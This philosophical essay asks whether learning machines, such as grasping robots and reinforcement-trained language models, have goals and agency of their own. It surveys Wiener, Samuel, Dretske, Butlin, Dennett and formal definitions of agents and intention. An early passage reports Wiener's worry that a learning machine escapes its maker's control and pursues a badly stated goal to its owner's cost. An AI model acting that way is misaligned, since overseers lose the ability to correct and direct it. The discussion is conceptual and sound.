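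Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, a checkers machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. It could consider only a fixed list of features, but he thought it showed originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted its strategy. He also concluded that it had escaped the "completely effective control" of its maker.

Samuel disagreed, although his program had begun beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. He published a reply to Wiener in *Science* four months later. In a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance,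 or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified.

The two men agreed about how such a program worked. In a 1962 essay quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), Samuel described a machine that tests its weights by its actual performance and alters them to perform better, without human help. He said it would "learn" from its experience, though he put the word in quotation marks. The two disagreed about whether the results of that learning were still the programmer's.

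Wiener's evidence supports his claim about control better than it supports any claim about goals. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He also retold *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In both cases the goal is a person's own, badly stated, so a machine can escape control while pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

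In 1952, Wiener denied that machines posed the dangers of "an independent will", as Samuel (1981) pointed out in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Wiener later came closer to crediting machines with purposes of their own when he compared them to a clever slave who ends up directing his master, because complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But unlike Samuel's checkers program, a slave has purposes before anyone gives him orders. Samuel considered Wiener's later fears largely unjustified.

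### Intentions at second hand

Samuel's description seems to fit the grasping robot. Its designers specified that objects should end up in the gripper, and tipping the ketchup bottle would be a subsidiary intention because it follows from that aim through a learning procedure they also wrote. But a step can serve someone's intention without being something they intend. If a café owner tells a new cook to use up the leftovers and the cook invents a soup, the soup is the cook's idea even though it serves the owner's aim. The robot's designers did not intend the bottle to fall over, so either the robot intended it or nobody did. Deriving the step from the designers' aim does not settle which. To conclude that nobody did, Samuel has to assume that the machine has no will, which is the point in dispute.

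Philosophers discuss the same idea as a distinction between original and derived agency. On the view that a machine's agency is derived, it comes from people, just as ink on a page means something only because people use it to mean something. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) sets out the sceptic's case that a robot's design ties it to the roboticist's intentions even when its behaviour surprises the roboticist, so a Mars rover merely extends the agency of the people who built it. If the sceptic is right, the fact that machines surprised Turing does not show that they had agency of their own.

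Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025) restates Samuel's position for current systems, including chatbots. He writes that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative one could have taken, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically unless developers have deliberately built in randomness. When a system does not fulfil its purpose, the manufacturer or operator changes it, which Rehak takes as further evidence that it is a tool.

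Determinism does not settle whose intention a system acts on. If physics fixed everything people did, a daughter's plans would still be her own and not her mother's. Correction from outside doesn't settle it either, since employers retrain their staff, who still have intentions of their own. The claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation would matter a great deal if true, but it does not follow from their purposes having come from outside. Checking it would require looking inside a system.

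The larger difficulty is that people's purposes also come from outside them. Nobody chooses to want food or company, and much of what people want later in life comes from parents, teachers and advertisers. If an outside origin made a purpose someone else's, people would have no purposes of their own.

Samuel anticipated this objection and wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. But many philosophers accept a third option, that the human will is real and has ordinary causes. They then have to explain which causes can produce a will, and they can't exclude a machine's training merely because it is a cause.

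A goal can be one's own even if someone else intended it. If a father decides before his daughter is born that she will love the violin, and makes sure that she does, the love is still hers. Engineers intend a robot's goals, whereas no one intended the goals evolution gave us, but that difference may not settle whether the robot's goals are its own. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, whose work Berkich discusses, argued in 2008 that being made for a purpose does not make an artifact deficient in any way. One of her examples of the blurred line between artifacts and natural things is the "robo-rat", a living rat whose movements people direct through electrodes in its body. No engineer designed the rat, but while the electrodes are steering it, its turns are more the operator's than its own.

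Baker had earlier been a leading sceptic about machines. In 1981 she argued that computers can't act, because forming an intention requires thinking of oneself as "I", and no amount of information processing can produce that perspective. Berkich replies that a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. Baker later allowed that a dog that digs up a bone reasons from its own point of view without having a concept of itself. Her 1981 argument depends little on whether a computer has a designer, because if information processing can't produce a first-person perspective, a computer that came together by accident would lack one too.

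Rehak also has a practical reason for denying that AI systems are agents. He thinks calling them agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy them. But those companies and authorities can be held responsible for what a system does whether or not it is an agent, just as a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone.

### Why learning might make behaviour one's own

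One can also ask how a system's behaviour came about, rather than who gave it its purposes. Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control what it does, which means that the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own, and that it comes to own this mechanism by learning. In his view, a newborn baby is not yet an agent, but becomes one by acting on the world and noticing the results.

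Räz illustrates this with a simple program that plays a defender against an invader. The invader shows an arrow, then moves one step to the left or right, and the defender must move to the same place to block it. At the start, the defender has no information about what the arrows mean. Each successful block makes the response that produced it more likely when the same arrow appears again. The designers wrote the rule for changing these probabilities, but the arrows' meanings came from the invader. If the invader had shown a right arrow before moving left, the same program would have learned the opposite response.

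This suggests a reply to Samuel. Even if everything that comes out of a machine must first have gone in, the programmer is not the only source. Kalashnikov and colleagues built the 2018 robot, but it learned from handling bottles that a bottle is easier to grip on its side.

Räz says only that a feature of a program is potentially up to the program when it isn't up to the designers. The number that comes up on a roulette wheel, for example, isn't up to either the manufacturer or the wheel. Behaviour that depends on the past isn't enough to show control either, since a leather shoe gradually takes the shape of a foot without controlling anything.

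Fred Dretske had a more specific account of what learning adds. He defined action as behaviour that thought governs. As Butlin presents the theory, a system's output is an action when three conditions hold:

1. Some type of internal state in the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce that type of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

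Suppose a bird pecks at various things while exploring and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. With experience, that state comes to trigger pecking because of this link with red pellets. Dretske held that the state then represents red pellets, and he was willing to say that the bird "thinks" or "believes" one is in front of it. What the state represents also helps to explain the bird's behaviour, since a state unrelated to pellets would not have come to trigger pecking.

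A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and turns the heating on, but an engineer linked that state to the heating. The correlation explains what the engineer did, whereas in the bird it explains a change in the bird. Dretske also discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that tracks the season, but evolution rather than learning linked that state to the colour change. On his theory, neither the thermostat nor the plant acts.

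The 2018 robot seems to belong in the same category as the bird. Its camera images produce internal activity that correlates with how objects are lying, and practice connected that activity to movements that worked. It is therefore surprising that Dretske's *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) concludes that intelligence can't be artificial. According to a footnote in Butlin, Dretske argued that genuine intelligence has to come from learning and that whatever comes from learning isn't artificial. Butlin finds this odd because Dretske's own 1988 book mentions learning in connectionist systems (neural networks). One way to make sense of the conclusion is to take "artificial" to describe how a state came about rather than what the machine is made of. On this reading, an engineer could build a machine that became intelligent but could not install the intelligence directly. The argument would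 then rule out intelligence in a robot whose every response a programmer wired in, but not in one that learned by grasping things.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply in the same issue of the journal, challenges even the ban on installation. It distinguishes between a machine acquiring an internal state and an existing state coming to represent something. Engineers could build in states "destined" to represent particular things once the machine starts dealing with its surroundings. For instance, they might give a robot a detector that responds to upright bottles and a weak link from the detector to a tipping movement. By Dretske's standard, the detector would represent nothing at first. After a few successful grasps had strengthened the link, the detector would represent upright bottles, as the engineers had planned.

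If this works, a state can get its meaning from the machine's own history even if the designers foresaw all of that history. Learning would make the behaviour the machine's own in Dretske's sense without making the machine less predictable to its designers. The newest robots somewhat resemble this case, because demonstrations shape their movements before they start to practise.

### Butlin's revision

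Butlin accepts that learning is necessary but thinks Dretske's conditions let in too much. His counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier. During training, some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. The network learns to output "panda" when that pattern occurs, and it learns this because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, so by Dretske's account it acts. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, as a heart does, and nobody considers a heart an agent.

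He proposes what he calls the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs depend on its inputs in a way that came about through a process involving learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the function of the process is to bring about more of a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

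Q-learning meets both conditions, because the value of a later success passes back to the action that made it possible. AlexNet fails the second, because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A robot programmed with an efficient route through a maze takes each turn for the sake of the next one, but it has learned nothing. Butlin requires the learning itself to respond to what the system's outputs lead to, so a system can't get its learning and its instrumental behaviour from separate sources.

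His verdicts on other systems show how the definition works.

| System | An agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs do not affect its later inputs |
| Q-learning system | Yes | Credit for later reward passes back to earlier actions |
| Learner that builds its own model of the environment | Yes | It looks several steps ahead before choosing |
| Learner that averages the total reward following each action | Yes | Where an action leads affects that total |
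| Bandit-problem solver | Generally not | The situation never changes, so no action can lead to a better one |
| Planner with a model supplied by its programmer | No | It looks ahead but has not learned |
| Reinforcement learner frozen after training | Yes | Past learning still explains its outputs |
| Supervised copy of a reinforcement learner | No | Its training did not track what its outputs led to |
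| Language model trained only to predict text | No | Its outputs in training did not affect its later inputs |

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and has to find out which pays best. A program can learn to do this well from its rewards alone, and researchers study the problem as part of reinforcement learning. But pulling one lever never puts the gambler in a position to pull a better one, so there is nothing instrumental to learn. Butlin's line therefore does not exactly match the textbook division between supervised and reinforcement learning.

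Butlin defines agents as things that perform actions, which are outputs with the right kind of cause. On this account, a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one when learning stops. He rejects the view that agency is the capacity to learn from consequences, because an untrained robot making random movements would then already be an agent, and a skilled robot would stop being one when engineers switched off further training.

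Living things rarely stop learning as completely as a frozen network does. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also distinguish reinforcement learners from systems that follow programmed logic, on the grounds that only the learners acquire abilities through practice. They note that animals also need practice to keep such abilities. A dog that nobody has told to sit for years may stop responding to the command, whereas a frozen network can go unused for a decade and perform exactly as before.

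Butlin's definition also distinguishes among the grasping robots, although he doesn't discuss them. Pinto and Gupta's Baxter made one choice per attempt and learned from a label that said whether the grasp had worked, which makes it close to AlexNet. The robot arms used by Levine and colleagues moved many times in each attempt, but their training could not have taught them to prepare for a later grasp. The 2018 robot meets the definition because it learned by Q-learning. The 96 robots that learned by imitating their own successful attempts are a less clear case. Imitation is supervised learning, but the outcome of whole attempts determines which movements the network imitates. Butlin's second condition concerns the process as a whole, so this probably counts as sensitivity to instrumental value, much as it does for the learner that averages total reward.

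### How a history could supply a goal

So far the instrumental view only sorts systems into those that have goals and those that don't. Butlin also wants to explain why the first group has goals, and he borrows an explanation from the philosophy of biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump. The selected-effects theory explains this by the heart's history: hearts exist today because pumping helped earlier animals, whereas the noise did not. A history of selection creates a standard, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning.

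Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but the leak has no function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea lists particular processes that do create functions, rather than looking for one definition that excludes all such cases. He includes both natural selection and learning from feedback, since both preserve features that had the right effects and can build up complex abilities. By this reasoning, the function of the panda pattern in AlexNet is to produce the output "panda".

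Having a goal requires more than having a function. A function can belong to a part, such as a heart or a pattern of activity, but Butlin attributes goals to whole systems because they interact with an environment over a sequence of steps. To have a goal, the system must use information about how its outputs relate to later feedback and change in ways that tend to bring greater reward. One can then explain some of its outputs by their contribution to reward over the episode. The 2018 robot tips the bottle because such movements have tended to lead to successful grasps. If a tip sends the bottle into an unreachable corner, the robot has failed by its own standard as well as the engineers'.

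A goal can belong to someone who set it, or to someone whose actions succeed or fail by it. A guide dog's trainer decided that it should stop at kerbs, but the dog does the stopping. On Butlin's account, the grasping robot's goal is its own in the same way that stopping at kerbs is the dog's. It is still the designers' goal in the first sense, because they defined the reward. Butlin also notes that every real form of learning comes from natural selection or from design, and that learning itself has a function. Samuel could fairly point out that the robot's learning procedure has its function because engineers wanted things picked up.

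Butlin also uses "goal" in a modest sense. He says that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what separates purposeful behaviour from habit in animals. (He requires more in his later work on acting for reasons.) A robot could have a goal in his sense without having anything that Anscombe or Davidson would recognise as an intention.

### Dennett's question, Swampman and the mimic

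In 1991 Dennett asked Dretske why the link between a state and a behaviour has to come from learning, rather than from evolution or design. Butlin first answers that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, but he admits that this answer is unsatisfying. It relies on the verdicts we want without justifying them. He adds that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew, a requirement he takes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. He then grants Dretske the point and says that a full justification would take more work.

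Independence from the designers is a good reason to favour learning over design. When a programmer writes the route through a maze, the knowledge of the maze is the programmer's, whereas a robot that has explored the maze may know a route that nobody else does. Dennett later described learning as a gradual handover of control from designers to the artificial agent, as Räz reports. But this isn't a reason to favour learning over evolution, which involves no designer whose knowledge could be handed over. A young spider spins its first web without practice, and each thread supports the next. Taken literally, Butlin's definition implies that the spider isn't acting, because it hasn't learned to do this, and most people would sooner give up the definition than accept that. Elsewhere in the paper, however, he says that goals can come from a history of "learning or selection", which might allow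 the spider to count as acting, and he recommends testing the proposal on animals.

Davidson devised a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys a man and, by coincidence, rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, greets the man's friends and goes home to his house. Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts at first, because no history connected its words and brain states to anything. Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

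Kasirzadeh and McGeer also emphasise practice, but they say that a physical double of a skilled creature would have the same skills. Their position is compatible with Butlin's. Swampman could ride a bicycle as well as the man it replaced, because an ability depends on what something can do now, but on Butlin's account whether Swampman has a goal depends on its past.

The disagreement is about whether "agent" describes only how a thing is now or also depends on its history. Sugar is soluble however it was produced, but a person with a veteran's scars and memories is not a war veteran unless they served in a war. The ordinary use of "act" seems closer to "soluble". If Swampman stopped a child from running into the road and, when asked why, said that a car was coming, most people would agree that it had acted without needing to know how it came to exist. Butlin can reply that intuitions about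 impossible cases are a poor guide, and that Swampman would start to acquire a history within minutes. But his view still implies that Swampman did not act in those first few minutes.

A supervised copy raises the same problem without needing a lightning strike. Engineers can record which movement the finished 2018 robot makes for each image and train a second network to choose the same movements. With enough data, the two will behave identically. Butlin counts the original as an agent but not the copy, because only the original's training responded to the results of its movements. For Butlin, saying that the copy tips bottles because this leads to good grasps would only describe where its training data came from.

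He insists on history because it distinguishes systems that are hard to tell apart by what happens at the moment of acting. Neither AlexNet nor a Q-learning system that plays Atari games does much reasoning about what to do before it produces an output, but their histories differ in a way that explains why AlexNet labels pictures and the Q-learning system makes moves that bring rewards later.

A drawback of Butlin's definition is that no test of behaviour could separate the agent from the copy if neither network is still learning. Knowing that a robot is an agent in this sense does not help predict what it will do next, but it helps a good deal in explaining why it behaves as it does.

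Copying the weights makes the distinction harder to maintain. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, two robots that had collected none of the data performed well with a policy shaped by other robots' attempts. Butlin says that his claims are about particular systems in operation, not about algorithms. If those two robots are agents, the history that makes them agents took place in other machines. But the supervised copy also owes its behaviour to a history in another machine, so Butlin would have to explain why such a history counts when it is passed on as weights but not when it is passed on as training data. He could say that the weights preserve the features that the learning shaped, whereas the copy acquired its features by a different process. That difference is real, but it seems a slight basis for deciding who is acting.

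### Language models after further training

Butlin applied his view to the language models of 2022, which learned mainly by predicting the next word of existing texts. In that training, a model's guess has no effect on the text that follows, and the feedback gives the right word. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so its outputs affect what it receives next, but its training gave it no chance to learn to exploit this. Butlin concludes that such a model does not produce one word for the sake of a later one, and isn't an agent. However, he thinks a model that can predict how a person will respond has one of the abilities that model-based agency needs. It would also have to evaluate the possible responses and choose its words accordingly.

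He mentions that developers had begun to train some models further with reinforcement learning, using people's judgements of their answers, but he does not assess those models. Such training is now standard, and readers can only infer what his two conditions imply about it.

The implication is clearest for models that learn by carrying out tasks. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and is scored at the end on whether the program works. What it writes changes what it reads next, and training strengthens outputs from successful attempts, so both conditions appear to be satisfied. If the model now writes a test before changing any code because doing so tended to produce working programs during training, then writing the test is an action by Butlin's standard.

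Training on single answers is less clear. If each word counts as an output, an answer is an episode with hundreds of steps and a reward at the end, and an early word can earn credit for what it made possible. If the whole answer counts as one output, the model answers a question, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated question, which looks much more like a bandit problem. Butlin treats the sentence as the output when he discusses translation systems that compare several complete sentences before giving one. Most chatbots, however, output each word before choosing the next, which favours counting each word as an output.

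Even after reinforcement learning, much of what language models produce still comes from predicting text. Butlin holds that reinforcement learners become agents by degrees, so a language model might be acting as an agent in some of its outputs and not in others. It might write that it is determined to finish a job because rewarded attempts contained similar sentences, or only because determined people have written such sentences, and the wording would be the same in both cases.

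This account also assigns a language model a different goal from the one its users usually have in mind. A user who asks a model to book a flight gives it a task, but the model's goal, in Butlin's sense, is whatever its training rewarded. Booking the flight serves that goal to the extent that training rewarded doing what users asked.

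## What formal definitions and proofs say about agency

To apply Butlin's definition, one has to know how a system acquired its behaviour. Daniel Dennett proposed a way of identifying agents that doesn't require this history. An observer takes the intentional stance towards a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from a system's physical make-up (the physical stance) or from its purpose (the design stance). Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven takes the design stance if they expect it to ring at seven because that is what alarm clocks are for. They don't need to know how its gears work or attribute desires to it.

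Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). The 2018 grasping robot does well by that standard, at least inside the bin. If we suppose that the robot wants the ball and has seen it roll left, we will expect the gripper to go left, and it usually does.

### Thermostats, lecterns and real patterns

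The intentional stance also works on a thermostat. If we treat it as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing that the room is at 18, we can predict that it will turn the heating on. Dennett accepted this, but many people take it to show that his standard is too easy to meet. If a thing has beliefs whenever someone finds it convenient to say so, agency looks like just a way of describing things.

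Part of Dennett's answer was that the intentional stance has to help the observer predict something they couldn't already. In a 1981 essay, he imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Attributing this belief and desire to the lectern correctly predicts that it won't move, but everyone knew that already. The stance saves a little effort in predicting a thermostat and an enormous amount in predicting a person, so for Dennett the difference between them is one of degree.

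Dennett gave the rest of his answer in the essay *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anybody has found it. His main example was the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid turn on and off according to a simple rule. Certain groups of five squares, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Following a glider takes far less work than computing every square at every step, and goes wrong only if the glider runs into something. Similarly, someone who predicted human behaviour atom by atom would miss what all the different ways of ordering shares from a broker have in common. Some descriptions are therefore better than others because of how the world is, but Dennett allowed that two quite different ones might do equally well, with nothing to decide between them.

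The grasping robot's movements contain a real pattern in this sense, since "it is going after the ball" summarises a long series of commands. But "water finds the easiest way downhill" also summarises many movements, and water does not search for a route. Compression shows that behaviour is ordered, but the order may or may not come from beliefs and desires.

Orseau and colleagues (2018) formally define an agent as a system whose behaviour can be compressed by naming an objective it pursues. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections in *Discovering Agents*. First, if a system only ever makes a single two-way choice, its behaviour is already too short for naming an objective to compress it. Second, the definition considers only what a system actually does, not what it would do in other conditions. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it were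 minimising the flow of water, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

### Usefulness as evidence

List keeps Dennett's method but treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, where Dennett had treated it as the definition. A driving licence, he points out, is a sign that someone can drive, but the licence isn't the ability. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and List thinks that we can believe in a machine's agency on the same grounds. By an agent he means something that acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs and desires. (He adds that an agent has free will if it has alternatives to choose from and its beliefs and goals control what it does. He doesn't try to settle whether any current system qualifies.)

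A critic will object that a description can be useful without being true. Sailors can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although there is no such sphere. List replies that usefulness, and especially indispensability, is at least good evidence that a description is true. He also argues that a low-level description doesn't exclude a high-level one, since people consist of cells and still vote for reasons. This second argument rebuts the claim that a machine can't be an agent because it is only running an algorithm, but it leaves the critic's objection unanswered, since the sphere is a high-level description that predicts well and is still false.

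List therefore needs a stricter test than usefulness. His test for free will is that describing a system as a choice-making agent must be clearly superior to describing it in other ways. He thinks a thermostat fails this test, and so does a simple chess computer, because one can treat the computer as a function from each position to the next. Dennett had used chess computers to argue the opposite, that nobody can hope to predict a good one without assuming that it wants to win. List concedes in a footnote that if stating the function requires mentioning the program's objective, the description may still involve choice.

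He also suggests that a system might count as an agent if it is so complex that no other explanation is feasible. Feasibility depends on who is explaining, so a new method of analysis could remove the case for a machine's agency without changing the machine. That would be absurd if explanatory success defined agency, but it is less troubling if success is only evidence of agency, since evidence often changes while the facts stay the same.

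Engineers already have another explanation for each of the grasping robot's commands. A search procedure tried out several commands and sent the one the network gave the highest value. To explain why the network gives tipping a bottle a high value, engineers do have to mention what tipping led to during training. But that explanation doesn't require the robot to believe anything about bottles while it moves.

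### Norms that come from staying in existence

Barandiaran and colleagues wanted agency to depend on how a system is organised, regardless of whether anyone finds it useful to call it an agent. As Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, they complained that many definitions relied on undefined terms such as perception, action and goal. In full, the three conditions of their 2009 definition are:

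1. **Individuality:** the system itself produces and maintains the boundary between it and its surroundings.
2. **Asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings, and does not merely undergo it.
3. **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity by norms, which come from what it needs in order to keep itself going.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, and it uses energy to swim towards sugar, although currents also carry it about. Without food it will fall apart, so swimming the wrong way is a failure for the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone judges it to be one. The definition allows for agents that are not alive, but examples are hard to find.

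The grasping robot gets a mixed result. Engineers decided that an arm, a camera and a computer make up one robot, and the robot does nothing to maintain itself as a unit. In 2018 seven arms collected data for a single network, so they could equally well be counted as one robot with seven arms. Asymmetry is less of a problem, because the arm has its own motors and the network's outputs determine when they run. The robot clearly fails on normativity, because grasping objects successfully does not keep the arm from wearing out, and it would still receive electricity and spare parts if it dropped every object for a year.

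Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. A robotic gripper can learn its own way to reach a goal, which is enough for what they call functional agency, but it doesn't generate the goal.

Self-maintenance gives a clear answer to the question of whose norms a system follows, but it fits human action badly. A hunger striker acts against what keeps her body going, and few actions are more plainly intentional. She is still a living thing that mostly maintains itself, so she counts as an agent, but the norm she is following does not come from her body's upkeep. Nor is it obvious that a need for upkeep would supply what the robot lacks. Robot vacuum cleaners drive back to their charging docks when the battery runs low, and would stop working if they didn't. That hardly shows that they mean to clean the carpet. (Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that electricity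 doesn't rebuild a vacuum cleaner in the way that food rebuilds a bacterium.)

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that, under any definition, whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices. They restate Barandiaran's conditions as four by separating having goals from adapting to pursue them. They claim that judging each condition first requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. A set of such choices is a reference frame.

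| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the system ends | A learning program may include its whole neural network or only the last few layers |
| Source of action | Which causes to include in the account | A falling wall seems to act by itself if one leaves out the wrecking ball |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees "wants" 20 degrees |
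| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but always in the same way to the same input |

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring from a system's behaviour which reward it is maximising. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other. Researchers therefore have to add a further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, before they can infer a specific goal from behaviour.

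Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective and no longer an objective feature of a system. Frame-dependence alone doesn't make a property less objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts about the passenger. Once an observer has chosen a frame, the speed is not up to them. In the same way, once someone has decided to count the training procedure as part of the robot, it is a fact that the robot changes after failed grasps.

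But the comparison with speed exposes a weakness in the argument. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof, so it is unknown whether anything about agency is the same in all frames.

Abel and colleagues also claim more than that agency is relative when they call the choices arbitrary. One of their examples is a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The rock would do nothing different if observers began to doubt it, which is a good reason to reject that goal whatever an observer prefers. Their definition leaves more for an observer to decide than Barandiaran and colleagues' does, because it requires only that a system have a boundary, not that it produce the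 boundary itself.

Kagan and colleagues try to avoid frames by measuring how a system processes information. In their scheme, a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. A robot meets this condition while it is training, but not once its weights are frozen. Yet whether the rule changes still depends on how one describes the robot. One can describe the robot in training as a network whose rule keeps changing, or as a larger system with a fixed learning rule and a very big memory that includes the weights.

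### Agents as systems that would adapt

We can reject the claim that the rock has a goal by considering what the rock would do if circumstances changed. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. Suppose experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, and give it enough trials to learn this. Heading left now gets the cheese with probability 0.7, so an agent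 will switch to the left. A clockwork mouse that always ran right would have done just as well at first, but it would not switch.

Further experiments can distinguish what the mouse pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. The mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

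A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy once training has stopped. Butlin, by contrast, counts the finished policy as an agent because past learning still explains its outputs.

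Suppose somebody swaps two wires in the grasping robot, so that the command to move left moves the gripper right. The robot will learn the new arrangement after enough new attempts if training continues, but it will keep moving the wrong way if training has stopped. In the earlier test, when experimenters pushed a ball away from the 2018 robot, the situation changed but each command still had its usual effect, and the robot had already learned what to do in such situations.

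A system with frozen weights can sometimes still adapt. For example, a language model told that two commands have been swapped can often adjust within the same conversation. It may then count as an agent, even though the grasping robot with frozen weights does not.

The number of agents in a system can depend on which variables a modeller includes. One common form of reinforcement learning has two parts, a critic that estimates how good each action is and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. In a detailed causal model of this system, Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different aims, since the critic tries to match the true reward and the actor tries to do what the critic rates highly. In a coarser model, they find one agent that pursues reward. They regard both models as accurate. Whether a system adapts, such as whether the mouse switches sides, still doesn't depend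 on anyone's opinion.

### Intention as a reason for choosing

A robot may adapt a push to its consequences without aiming at all of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines which outcomes of a choice an agent intends. In the simplest version, an agent that takes action *a* intends outcome *o* if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent as *a*, had that other action also been certain to bring about *o*.

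In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were certain to come anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good for him, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The test also agrees with Anscombe that a man who pumps poisoned water into a house only because it is his job does not intend to poison the people inside, since he would have no reason to stop pumping if the poison were certain to reach the house without him.

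Some people act only because several reasons add up, so the full definition allows for a set of outcomes, Y. Leaving aside a further restriction to particular circumstances, an agent with policy π intends the outcomes in Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have produced them

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. Utility measures how good the results are for the agent.

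In the Q-learning example, pushing the object away from the wall and then grasping it is worth 0.9, and grasping it at the wall is worth 0. Suppose the push also makes a scraping noise, and the alternative is to grasp the object at once.

| Certain to happen even without the push | Value of grasping at once | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The scraping noise | 0 | No |
| The object comes away from the wall | 1 | Yes |
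| Both | 1 | Yes, but the set is larger than necessary |

By this definition, the robot intends to get the object away from the wall but does not intend to make the noise. Ward and colleagues reach a similar result for a robot that fetches coffee. The robot counts as intending to get the beans because it would skip that step if it already had them.

The table relies on facts about the bin, but the definition refers to the agent's own beliefs and utilities, and a Q-learning robot has only its stored values. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version for systems whose beliefs nobody can examine, in which observers fix an outcome and see whether the policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the system makes the best choice under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. The grasping robot is far from meeting those conditions.

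If someone moves the object away from the wall, the robot will grasp it without pushing, as the behavioural version requires. A robot with two handwritten rules, one for objects at the wall and one for all others, would do the same. A more revealing test would leave the object in place and cut a gap in the wall so that a finger fits behind the object, which would make the push unnecessary. A frozen robot whose network doesn't register the gap will push anyway. The simple Q-learner in the example will stop pushing only after it happens to try a grasp at the wall, because its stored value for that grasp is 0 and only trying the grasp can raise that value.

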